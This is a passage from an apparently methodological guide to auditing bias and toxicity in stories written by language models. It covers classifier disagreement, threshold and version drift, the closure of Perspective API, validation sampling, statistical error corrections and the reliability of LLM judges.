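Many of these associations are harmless, such as the one between being a child and being a student. To separate them from stereotypes, 247 people in the UK rated how harmful the associations were. Of the 784 associations found when the researchers pooled all languages, the raters judged 118 (15%) harmful. The headline figure of over 1,500 associations is therefore much higher than the number of harmful stereotypes. But raters in the UK may have missed some that are hurtful mainly to speakers of Hindi or Arabic.

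Still, even the best models produced 20 to 30 harmful associations. All 23 models linked non-binary people with the arts, and low income with little education. Ten models linked high income with being Jewish, an old antisemitic stereotype that can appear in a story about a generous and happy family.

Asking language models to look for such stereotypes may not be enough. When the same 23 models rated the associations, their ratings matched the human verdict of harmful or harmless 77% of the time on average. If that figure refers to the same 784 associations, calling every one harmless would have matched more often, 85% of the time. The models tended to overrate harm involving gender and underrate harm involving attributes such as income, education and age. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on the best-known kinds of bias.

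### Hostility in polite words

The harms so far involve little or no hostility. Toxicity classifiers can also miss hostility itself when the wording is mild. Piedras and colleagues built a benchmark called SASS to show this, with 250 short texts in 10 categories. Eight categories contain harmful texts, one contains neutral texts and one contains harmless texts that might trigger a false alarm, most of them with swear words. The three researchers rated each text themselves. Average scores for some of the categories were:

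| Category | Researchers' rating | Perspective's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Sexual harassment | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Misogyny | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Blackmail | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Harmless, mostly with swearing | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Neutral | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Perspective gave "Boys are better at math than girls, it's just a fact" a toxicity score of 0.25, and gave an excited remark about a "freaking crazy" surfing feat 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 34 of the 250 texts. Only about 9 of these were among the 181 that the researchers considered toxic, a true positive rate of 5%.

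That figure doesn't measure how much Perspective misses in ordinary text. The researchers wrote 15 of the 25 texts in each category by trying out ideas on Perspective and keeping those with suitable scores, so a poor result was almost guaranteed. They also assumed that the writer meant harm when they rated the texts, so "You shouldn't think that way" counts as gaslighting in SASS, though many people would find it harmless. The benchmark does show that polite hostility can score low, which matters for stories because villains often make polite threats.

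In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared Perspective with human labels on two sets of about 1,000 GPT-3 texts that nobody had selected to fool it. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa), was 0.36 for continuations of sentences from the web and only 0.15 for statements that GPT-3 invented for people in heated conversations.

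Perspective gave very low scores to some texts that people had labelled toxic. A complaint about a roommate stomping around "like a elephant on coke" scored 0.14, and a text that began by telling someone to get their head out of their "backside" scored 0.05. Neither contains strong swear words. Perspective also made the opposite mistake, giving 0.64 to a passage about a man whose friends told him that he looked like an idiot, which people had labelled "not toxic". The passage reads like part of a story, and its point is the man's embarrassment.

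### What a low toxicity score still shows

Much of this criticism is that classifiers built to find abuse in online comments miss other kinds of harm. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Perspective may have agreed better with people on the first set of texts because those texts were more like online forum posts. When such a classifier finds almost nothing in thousands of stories, that is evidence that open abuse is rare in them, which could not be said of text from the models of 2020.

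How strong the evidence is depends on the kind of hostility. Suppose a classifier flags none of 1,000 stories. By a standard rule, one can then be 95% confident that it would flag at most 3 in 1,000 stories by the same model. Dividing this by the true positive rate gives an upper limit for the share of stories that are truly hostile:

- For open abuse, take the 54% estimated for martin-ha's model on comments. The limit is 0.3% / 0.54, or about 0.6% of stories.
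- For veiled hostility, take the 5% from SASS as a worst case. The limit is 0.3% / 0.05, or 6% of stories.

The same clean result thus nearly rules out frequent insults, but up to one story in 17 could still contain the kind of hostility that SASS collects.

Measures of communion and agency detect some of what toxicity and sentiment miss, such as the gender gaps that Baumler and Daumé found and the differences between sons and daughters in *Once Upon a Bias*. They should also detect benevolent ageism, which would appear as high communion and low agency.

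These measures would not reveal that a group is missing, that girls' stories mention hair more often, or that rich characters are often Jewish. They may not even reveal the unequal roles in Priya's story. John helps and Priya is grateful, so a classifier might label the sentences about both of them communal. To find the inequality, an auditor has to record who helps whom and count how often each group receives help.

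## Would another classifier, threshold or year give the same result?

Two auditors can score the same stories and reach opposite conclusions about whether a language model is biased if they use different classifiers, different thresholds, or the same classifier in different years.

### Three measures of the same texts

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, tested how much such choices matter. They gave GPT-2 the BOLD prompts, which are beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about women and men, and collected 20 continuations of each. They scored the texts for toxicity with Detoxify, for sentiment with VADER and for regard, and divided the averages:

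ratio = average score for women / average score for men

With continuations of 10 tokens, the toxicity ratio was 1.07, so the texts about women scored 7% higher. With 50 tokens, it was 1.43. The regard ratio fell slowly as the texts got longer, while the sentiment ratio hardly changed. An auditor using VADER could have reported no bias, while one using Detoxify could have reported a gap of 7% or 43%, depending on the length of the texts.

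Length may matter partly because Akyürek and colleagues scored the prompt and the continuation together. When the continuation has only 10 tokens, much of the scored text comes from Wikipedia and not from GPT-2. But the pattern also depended on the prompts. They repeated the toxicity test with short templates such as "The woman is the most" and got these ratios:

| Prompts | 10 tokens | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
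|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Templates | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.23 |

With the templates, the gap did not grow with length. For 10-token continuations of the BOLD prompts, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reversed the gap, so that the texts about men scored as more toxic.

Ratios are unstable when scores are close to zero. In a comparison of religions, texts about Sikhism had 18 times the average toxicity of texts about Hinduism at 10 tokens, but only 3.8 times at 40. Averages of 0.018 and 0.001 would give the first ratio, and averages of 0.038 and 0.010 the second. With those averages, the difference would grow from 0.017 to 0.028 even as the ratio fell. Current models write so little toxic text that an auditor should report the difference as well as any ratio.

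### Two tools for the same quality

Akyürek and colleagues also scored texts by GPT-3 with two tools for toxicity and two for sentiment. The ratios for 10-token continuations at a temperature of 1.0 were:

| Prompts | Detoxify | Perspective API | VADER | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.83 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Templates | 1.22 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 1.39 |

On the BOLD prompts, Detoxify scored the texts about women as 83% more toxic than those about men, while Perspective scored them as 15% less toxic. The two tools disagreed in the same way at all four combinations of length and temperature, so sampling chance is an unlikely explanation. The disagreement over sentiment is weaker evidence, because a footnote links the DistilBERT tool to a version of the model trained to answer questions, which may not be a sentiment classifier.

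Detoxify and Perspective can nevertheless rank individual texts almost identically. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), their scores for texts by a modified version of Google's Gemma 2 2B had a correlation of 0.91. A correlation this high still leaves room for opposite group gaps. If the scores from each tool have a standard deviation of 0.20, the difference between the two scores for the same text has a standard deviation of

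0.20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.91)) = 0.085

Suppose Detoxify scores texts about women 0.03 higher than Perspective does, on average, and both give texts about men the same average score. This would barely affect the correlation between the two tools, but it would change the gap (women minus men) from −0.01 with Perspective to +0.02 with Detoxify. A high correlation between two tools therefore doesn't guarantee that they will give the same difference between groups.

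### Error or a different construct?

Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it is meant to measure the same construct as Perspective. If the two disagree about which group's texts are more toxic, and the disagreement isn't due to chance, at least one of them is wrong.

Toxicity and regard are different things, so measures of them can disagree without either being wrong. One GPT-2 text in Akyürek and colleagues' study describes the rape of a bride. Detoxify gave it a toxicity score of 0.98, which is reasonable for such a disturbing sentence, but being the victim of a crime does not lower anyone's regard for her. In another text, about "the ladies", someone calls a man a fool, and the toxicity score is 0.88. An auditor who counted either text as hostility toward women would be misreading a score that may well be correct.

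Template sentences like Kiritchenko and Mohammad's, which differ only in the person mentioned, can help locate errors. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) compared four measures on such sentences. Perspective's toxicity scores showed no gap between groups, regard scores showed a very small one (a Cohen's d of about 0.09), and sentiment scores showed a moderate one. The largest gap was in gender polarity, which measures how closely a text's words are associated with women or men. It is meant to react to gendered words, so its gap is not clearly an error. The sentiment gap is more likely to be an error, because the sentences about each group expressed the same emotions.

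Two classifiers can agree and still both be wrong. For example, two classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data may both have learned to overestimate the toxicity of harmless sentences about gay people.

The prompts can also change the answer when the classifier stays the same. Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, tested five families of language models with six sets of prompts. For each set except *RealToxicityPrompts*, they calculated the share of groups whose rate of toxic or negative texts might be above the model's overall rate. A group counted unless the data clearly showed otherwise. They used the same regard classifier for two of the sets:

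| Model | Regard prompts (6 groups) | HolisticBiasR prompts (hundreds of groups) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 50% | 84.5% |
| BLOOM 3B | 83% | 63.3% |

OPT-175B had the worst result on the larger set but one of the better results on the smaller one, where BLOOM 3B was worst. The smaller set is a poor basis for ranking models because it has only six groups, so the difference between 50% and 83% is two groups.

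Overall toxicity and the disparity between groups can also move in opposite directions. Esiobu and colleagues tried to reduce bias in GPT-2 by adding a computed string of words to each prompt. On one set of prompts, the share of toxic texts rose from 11.9% to 17.2%, while the share of groups counted as disadvantaged fell from 71% to 57%. The model wrote more toxic text but apparently spread it more evenly across groups, so whether this is an improvement depends on what the auditor wanted to measure.

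These results are for models from 2019 to 2023 that had not been trained as assistants, but researchers still use much the same tools. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) uses the regard classifier, VADER and Detoxify to measure gaps between men and women and between White and Black people. It counts a text as toxic if any of Detoxify's categories scores above 0.5.

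### Moving the threshold

The cut-off of 0.5 is a convention. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations with chatbots, used 0.1 for Detoxify to match an earlier study. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers using Perspective chose thresholds such as 0.7 ad hoc and often did not report them.

A change from 0.5 to 0.7 can reverse a group gap. Suppose that five stories about each character get these toxicity scores:

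| | Scores | Average | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 0.10, 0.20, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.42 | 60% | 0% |
| Rebecca | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.43 | 40% | 40% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the share of stories classified as toxic is 20 percentage points higher for Thomas than for Rebecca, but at 0.7 it is 40 points higher for Rebecca. Their average scores are almost equal. The result reverses because more of Thomas's stories have middling scores and more of Rebecca's have high ones.

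Changing the threshold can reverse the gap between two groups only if one group has the larger share of stories above one threshold and the other group has the larger share above another. An auditor can check this by plotting the share of stories above every threshold, with one curve for each group. If the curves never cross, changing the threshold can change the size of the gap but not its direction.

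*BEAVER* (2025) gives a real example, comparing language models instead of groups. It presents a method for checking how likely a model is to break a rule, such as a ban on toxic text. The table shows how many of 318 prompts it found risky when Detoxify's threshold changed and everything else stayed the same:

| Model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 251 | 246 | 242 | 227 |
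| Qwen2.5 14B | 245 | 241 | 238 | 230 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 243 | 232 | 226 | 201 |

No model moved into a different risk band, but comparisons between models were less stable. This matters for an audit of groups, which depends on similar comparisons. Gemma had more risky prompts than Qwen at the three lower thresholds but fewer at 0.8, and Qwen's lead over Llama grew from 2 prompts to 29.

*ShareChat* reports that Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool give substantially different toxicity rates. The two rates are not comparable, because the moderation tool applies its own internal cut-offs. Rates from martin-ha's model and Perspective are not comparable either.

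### The same texts in a later year

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested whether Perspective's scores had changed over time. In February 2023 they rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*, whose scores dated from 2020. The number of prompts above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts lost the label "toxic" and 232 gained it. They report a net fall of 49%, but their counts give 46%.

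The change was largest at the top of the scale. About 25,000 sentences in the dataset originally scored 0.75 or more, but only 5,228 did after rescoring. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores was 0.097 for toxicity and 0.189 for threats, a narrower attribute, so an audit of threats in stories would have been even harder to repeat.

Such changes can distort rankings. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, included a toxicity test of 37 language models. Its maintainers scored each model's texts only once, when they added the model, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts in April 2023, about six months after HELM began, the share of toxic texts changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.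 The ranks of the models with the smallest shares of toxic text hardly changed.

Drift can also make a new method look better than it is. The paper on UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. A few months later, the same texts scored 23.6%. The paper had taken its results for competing methods from an older study, and UDDIA compared less well with them once all the methods had scores from the same classifier version.

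Scoring all stories on the same day largely avoids the effects of classifier updates. Comparisons between years are riskier because an update can change how the classifier scores text about particular groups, as happened when Jigsaw tried to stop Perspective from penalising the word "gay". If an audit of stories about gay characters found a gap in 2019 and a repeat found none in 2023, the language model might have improved, or the classifier alone might have.

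Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated texts along with their scores and the date of scoring. For benchmarks that grow over time, they suggest a fixed control set of texts that the maintainers rescore whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, all the older results need rescoring.

### The end of Perspective API

Nobody will be able to rescore anything with Perspective API after it closes on December 31, 2026. According to the closure notice, AI has advanced and there is "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool, and it stopped taking requests for larger quotas in February, so an auditor with many old stories may not be able to score them all before the closure.

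Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers tested it as a classifier, often against competitors. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussions and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques.

Using the same tool to filter training data and to evaluate the resulting models can hide the tool's errors. If a developer removes every text that Perspective flags, including many harmless ones in African American English, the trained model will rarely write in that dialect, and its stories will get low toxicity scores. An auditor using Perspective would read those scores as a success and could not tell from them that the dialect was missing.

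Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between May 22 and August 28, 2026, to preserve a record. Their archive has scores for 5.9 million texts, including *RealToxicityPrompts*, almost two million Civil Comments and about 31,000 records from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas and stories from Reddit. It also has record numbers and the time of each query, but users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

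An auditor can use the archive to compare another classifier with Perspective on the same texts and judge whether an older finding would have looked different with the other classifier. The archive has no Perspective scores for new stories. Its scores come only from the summer of 2026, when Perspective may have behaved differently from the version used in a 2021 paper.

### What a fixed version solves

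Auditors can repeat old measurements with a downloaded classifier, such as martin-ha's model or Detoxify, if they keep the same version, software settings and length limit. Nobody can shut the classifier down, and outsiders can test it as often as they like.

OpenAI's moderation tool may score the same story differently in a later year. According to Hartmann and colleagues, users reach it under a single name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can be downloaded and saved, but they take their definition of harm from a written prompt. An auditor has to save that prompt too, because a new wording can change the scores.

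A fixed version also keeps its faults, so Martin-ha's model will go on giving high scores to harmless sentences about Muslims. Training data from 2017 or earlier contains no examples of insults invented since. Retraining Perspective was a reasonable response to new slurs, but Jigsaw neither numbered the versions nor kept the old ones available.

Using a fixed version of a classifier also doesn't settle what its score means. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration, rejected Perspective and Detoxify because their scores do not measure severity. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier combines reproducible scores with a clear statement of what it measures and where it stops being valid. For now, they recommend human labels where possible, or open models with calibrated scores.

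### Do short tests predict results on stories?

Many bias tests use phrase completions instead of stories. These tests need fewer resources and no classifier, so they would be a convenient substitute if they predicted how a model writes at length. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do for gender and occupation.

In the short test, Lum and colleagues gave a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities that the next word would be male ("he", "his") or female ("she", "her"). The test covered 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female workers. For the longer tests, they had the models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have the occupation, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for English learners. They collected 30 or 64 texts per occupation and counted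 a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male.

They calculated three measures for every test. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between men and women, skew is the average lean toward men, and stereotype is the average lean toward the gender that is more common in the occupation. Two invented models show how these can differ:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
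| Male share, stories about carpenters | 80% | 80% |
| Male share, stories about nurses | 20% | 80% |
| Neutrality (0 = even split) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Skew | 0 | 0.6 |
| Stereotype | 0.6 | 0 |

Model A follows stereotypes, and model B makes most characters male whatever their job. Either model could seem unbiased to an auditor who calculated only one measure.

The rank correlations between the short test and the longer ones, across seven language models, were:

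| Longer test | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User descriptions | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The short test also failed for choosing a model. It rated the 13B version of Llama 2 the least biased of three sizes, but that version came out best in only three of the nine longer comparisons, as often as a random pick would.

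With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study cannot rule out a moderate relationship, especially for skew in bedtime stories. Its results do show that a strong one can't be assumed. Lum and colleagues repeated the comparison for the Llama 2 models with ten wordings of each test, and the correlations stayed low. The short test's results also varied more with the wording than the longer tests' results did.

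The longer tests did not predict one another either. Across the study's nine models, results for bedtime stories had an average rank correlation of 0.04 with those for user descriptions and 0.06 with those for English exercises. A model that treats men and women evenly in bedtime stories may not do so in other kinds of writing.

Lum and colleagues counted pronouns, so their results do not show whether gaps in toxicity, sentiment or agency carry over from short texts to stories. Akyürek and colleagues' toxicity ratios changed between 10 and 50 tokens, which gives some reason to doubt that they do. An auditor studying stories should have the model write stories, using the length and kind of prompt that its users would choose.

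## How can an auditor check and correct the scores?

The swap test measures how a classifier reacts to names and pronouns, but it doesn't detect other errors. To find those, people have to read and label some of the stories. The auditor can then estimate how often the classifier is wrong about each group and correct the gap between the groups' scores.

### Drawing and labelling a validation sample

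A validation sample is a set of stories that people label so that the auditor can compare their labels with the classifier's. It should include stories about every group, because error rates can differ between groups. It should also cover the whole range of scores, because an auditor who read only flagged stories would find false alarms but not the stories the classifier should have flagged but didn't.

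Several people should label each story independently, using a written definition and without seeing its score. The human check by Muthukumarana and colleagues in *Once Upon a Bias* is a useful model. Its three reviewers had a separate code for pairs they could not judge, and noted evidence from the text where possible. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was between 0.76 and 0.80 for agency, communion, ability and family. The paper also describes its reviewers, who were all aged 18 to 25, native speakers of Sinhala and trained in engineering. Other readers might have judged the stories differently.

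Agreement about hostility may be lower. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of mostly implicit insults on which annotators agreed only moderately. When people disagree that much, an auditor can't easily tell a classifier's mistake from an ambiguous story.

Rare toxicity makes validation expensive. Suppose that 1% of the stories about a group are toxic, and that the classifier has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 4%. A random sample would estimate these rates with the following 95% margins of error:

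| Stories labelled | Toxic stories among them | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | ±28 points | ±1.2 points |
| 5,000 | 50 | ±13 points | ±0.5 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | ±9 points | ±0.4 points |

These numbers are for one group, so an audit of two groups needs twice as many labels. The auditor can find toxic stories with fewer labels by sampling a larger share of the flagged stories than of the unflagged ones. With these error rates, the classifier flags 466 of 10,000 stories, and 70 of the 466 are toxic. An auditor who reads 200 flagged stories would find about 30 toxic ones, compared with about two in 200 stories drawn at random. The auditor must still read many unflagged stories to find misses, and must allow for the unequal sampling when calculating the error rates.

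### Recovering the true share

An auditor who knows the error rates can solve the observed-rate formula for p, the share of stories that are truly toxic:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the earlier example of a false gap, the classifier flagged 1.69% of stories about group A and 4.66% of those about group B. The true positive rate was 70% for both, and the false positive rates were 1% and 4%. The correction gives

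A: (0.0169 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01) = 0.01

B: (0.0466 − 0.04) / (0.70 − 0.04) = 0.01

Both groups have a true rate of 1%, so the gap of almost three points disappears.

In practice, the auditor has only estimates of the error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty. With N scored stories, and a validation sample containing h harmless and t toxic ones, the standard error of p is approximately

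√[ observed × (1 − observed) / N + (1 − p)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / h + p² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / t ] / (TPR − FPR)

The first term under the root comes from the limited number of scored stories, the second from the uncertain false positive rate and the third from the uncertain true positive rate. With 10,000 scored stories and 1,000 random labels per group, the 95% intervals are:

| Group | Corrected share | Interval if error rates were known exactly | Interval with estimated error rates |
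|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.4% | 0% to 2.0% |
| B | 1.0% | 0.4% to 1.6% | 0% to 3.0% |

For group B, about 85% of the variance comes from the false positive rate. A one-point error in that rate shifts the corrected share by about 1.5 points, which is more than the true share.

The auditor could also ignore the classifier and count the toxic stories among the 1,000 labelled ones. Finding 10 would give an estimate of 1.0% with a margin of about 0.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for group B's corrected score. When toxicity is rare, this correction can therefore give a less precise estimate than the labels alone.

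The correction works better for common qualities. Suppose half of all sentences are agentic, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. With very many scored sentences, the interval for the corrected estimate is about 25% narrower than the interval from counting the labelled sentences alone.

### Why each group needs its own error rates

Pooling the two groups' validation samples would require fewer labels, but in the example it would widen the false gap from 3.0 to 4.4 points. The pooled false positive rate would be 2.5%, giving a corrected share of −1.2% for group A and 3.2% for group B. The gap would grow because the correction subtracts the same amount from both observed rates and then divides by a number below 1. A negative share is impossible, so the auditor could at least tell that the error rates do not fit.

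Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this problem when comparing two language models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, a correction that used the same error rates for both models confidently ranked the better model below the worse one. Fiedler proposes checking the quantity in the correction's denominator, called Youden's J:

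J = TPR − FPR

A low J makes the corrected result unstable. If J differs between the groups being compared, the auditor should not use the same error rates to correct them. When the language model Mistral Large judged the biology answers, J was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for those by Qwen 2.5.

An auditor should compare the groups' false positive and false negative rates separately. Similar values of J are not enough, as Fiedler also warns. In the example with groups A and B, J is 0.69 for A and 0.66 for B, but the false positive rate is four times as high for B.

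### Combining a few labels with many scores

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning, which uses people's labels to correct the classifier's total directly. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but the auditor has to choose the stories people label at random, and each story must have a known, nonzero probability π of being chosen.

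In the simplest version, every story gets a corrected value. For a story that nobody has read, this is the classifier's label, 1 for toxic or 0 for harmless. For a story that people have labelled, it is

corrected value = classifier's label + (human label − classifier's label) / π

Dividing by π lets each labelled story stand in for similar ones that nobody read. For the 10,000 stories about group B, the calculation could go like this:

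1. The classifier flags 466 stories, so the uncorrected total is 466.
2. The auditor draws 200 of the flagged stories at random (π = 0.43) and 800 of the 9,534 unflagged ones (π = 0.084), and people label all 1,000.
3. People find that 170 of the 200 flagged stories are harmless. Each one lowers the total by 1/0.43, or about 2.3, which makes 396 altogether.
4. They find three toxic stories among the 800 unflagged ones. Each one raises the total by 1/0.084, or about 12, which makes 36 altogether.
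5. The corrected total is 466 − 396 + 36 = 106, so the estimated share is 1.06%.

The margin of error is about 0.5 points, roughly what the auditor would get by labeling 1,800 randomly chosen stories without a classifier. The classifier saved the auditor about 800 labels by identifying the stories most likely to be toxic. This margin is a rough estimate because it depends on only three missed stories.

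The auditor repeats the calculation for group A and compares the two shares. For a more complex comparison, such as one that also accounts for story length, the auditor can use the corrected values in a regression instead of the classifier's labels. Egami and colleagues also describe a fuller version, in which a statistical model first predicts the human labels from the classifier's output and other information about each text.

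*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the same idea. In the basic case of a random sample, the auditor averages the classifier's scores over all stories and adds the average of human rating minus score in the sample, which the paper calls the rectifier. If the average agency score is 0.70 for Thomas's stories, but human ratings in the sample are on average 0.09 lower than the scores, the corrected average is 0.61. If Rebecca's average is 0.50 and people rate her stories on average 0.07 higher than the classifier does, her corrected average is 0.57. The correction reduces the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.04.

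A poor classifier can make this estimate less precise than the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, that is chosen from the data. At λ = 0, the method uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the basic version. With the best weight and far more scored than labelled stories, n labels are worth about

n / (1 − r²)

labels, where r is the correlation between scores and human ratings. With r = 0.67, the correlation that the communion dictionary reached on bedtime stories, 200 labels would be worth about 360. With the agency dictionary's 0.25, they would be worth only 213. Those were rank correlations for differences between paired stories, so the numbers are only a rough guide. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the number of labels in advance. It warns that researchers who treat machine labels as if they were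 human ones will plan for too small a sample.

Both methods need labels from the audit's own stories. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labelled texts come from an older collection with a different share of positive cases. The Rogan–Gladen correction can still work then, if the classifier's error rates have not changed. That assumption is risky when an auditor reuses labels of online comments to correct scores for stories.

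### What uncorrected errors do to a regression

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) explain in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that classifier errors that depend on the group can push a result in any direction, and that in a regression with several variables even random errors can exaggerate an effect. Researchers often assume that errors can only hide real differences, which would make any difference they find more credible, but this holds only in simple cases with random errors.

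TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested whether toxicity was related to the number of likes a comment received, using 448,000 news-site comments that people had labelled for toxicity. Perspective API classified the same comments with an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79, but it was more likely to mislabel a harmless comment as toxic if the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Comments with more likes were slightly less toxic according to Perspective's labels, but this direct effect was undetectable with the human labels. A researcher who relied on Perspective would therefore have reported a finding caused by its errors.

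High accuracy also gives little protection against misleading results when effects are small. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% intervals calculated from them contained the true value only 40% of the time. Effects in story audits are often small too, such as the sentiment gap of 0.27 standard deviations between Abby and John.

Few researchers correct for classifier errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers. In 85% of them, the researchers reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one study used a correction. Readers can learn from an F1 score that the classifier makes mistakes, but not whether those mistakes produced the result.

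### Can a language model replace the human labels?

An LLM judge has a clear advantage over an off-the-shelf classifier because the auditor can define what it measures. The auditor can ask it whether anyone in the story is hostile to Rebecca, which a toxicity score doesn't measure. But the judge's answers are still machine labels, and an auditor has to check them like any others.

Baumler and Daumé used Llama 3 70B as a judge for their main results. They gave it a story and a statement, such as that the doctor in the story is a woman, and accepted the statement if the model assigned "yes" a probability above 0.8. They chose this cut-off after looking through the data. Ten graduate students then labelled 560 story-statement pairs, 56 each. Agreement between the students and the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.768 overall, 0.782 for gender and 0.757 for traits such as likability and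 assertiveness.

That agreement is good, but it is an average over 56 kinds of label, with only about ten examples of each, so it doesn't show whether the judge made more mistakes about women or men. Reading the labels revealed one systematic error. When an unfinished story broke off at "Sherry was happy to be marrying her", the judge labelled Sherry's partner as a woman. In every such story, "her" was the start of a phrase like "her fiancé". Baumler and Daumé removed these cases.

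They report no human check of the three off-the-shelf classifiers that produced their toxicity, sentiment and agency scores. The judge's labels would have allowed a partial check of the agency classifier. If students labelled competitive did not score higher on agency than those labelled unassertive, the classifier would evidently be measuring something other than agency.

A much newer language model, GPT Astra-6, did worse at judging bedtime stories. Muthukumarana and colleagues gave it the same 50 pairs of stories and the same criteria as their human reviewers. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was between 0.18 and 0.36 for the four qualities with enough usable pairs. The reviewers had agreed well with one another, so vague criteria probably don't explain the model's low agreement with them.

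The tasks were too different for the two results to show that the older judge is better. One pronoun can settle whether a doctor is a woman. To decide whether one of two heroes is slightly more assertive, the judge had to weigh everything both of them do and choose from five answers instead of two. An auditor therefore cannot use a judge's success at identifying gender as evidence that it can measure agency.

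Other recent comparisons also found that reliability depends on the task. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, many about differences between groups, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses and the smaller ones for about half. For some models, the rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology. The risk was highest, at nearly 70%, for results close to the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05. The sentiment gap between Abby and John is also close to that threshold (adjusted p = 0.046), although it came from a classifier and not from a language model judge.

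A judge may also err consistently in one direction. Kath and colleagues describe a test in which the language models Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few texts as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat labelled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across datasets and prompts. These models are old, but the test shows why averaging repeated answers from the same judge may not remove its bias.

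A judge can still be useful when combined with human labels. Lee and colleagues calculated when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than a direct human count that uses the same number of labels. None of seven judges met that threshold when predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval.

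Correcting the scores widens the confidence intervals, which makes real effects easier to miss. Baumann and colleagues found that correction methods brought false findings down to the expected rate but could increase the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels kept false findings at around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without correction. An auditor with a small budget may do best to have people read 100 well-chosen stories and accept that they will miss a modest gap.

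### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the scoring and to judge whether errors could explain the gap. For the audit of groups A and B, the report could include these entries:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier and version | martin-ha/toxic-comment-model, with the date of download and the software version |
| Text unit | Whole stories; the 3% over 512 tokens were split in two |
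| Pooling rule | For split stories, the higher of the two scores |
| Threshold | 0.5, fixed before scoring; the gap at 0.3 and 0.7 is in an appendix |
| Validation sample | 1,000 random stories per group, three labels each, with the agreement between labellers |
| Error rates, group A | True positive rate 70% ± 28 points; false positive rate 1% ± 0.6 points |
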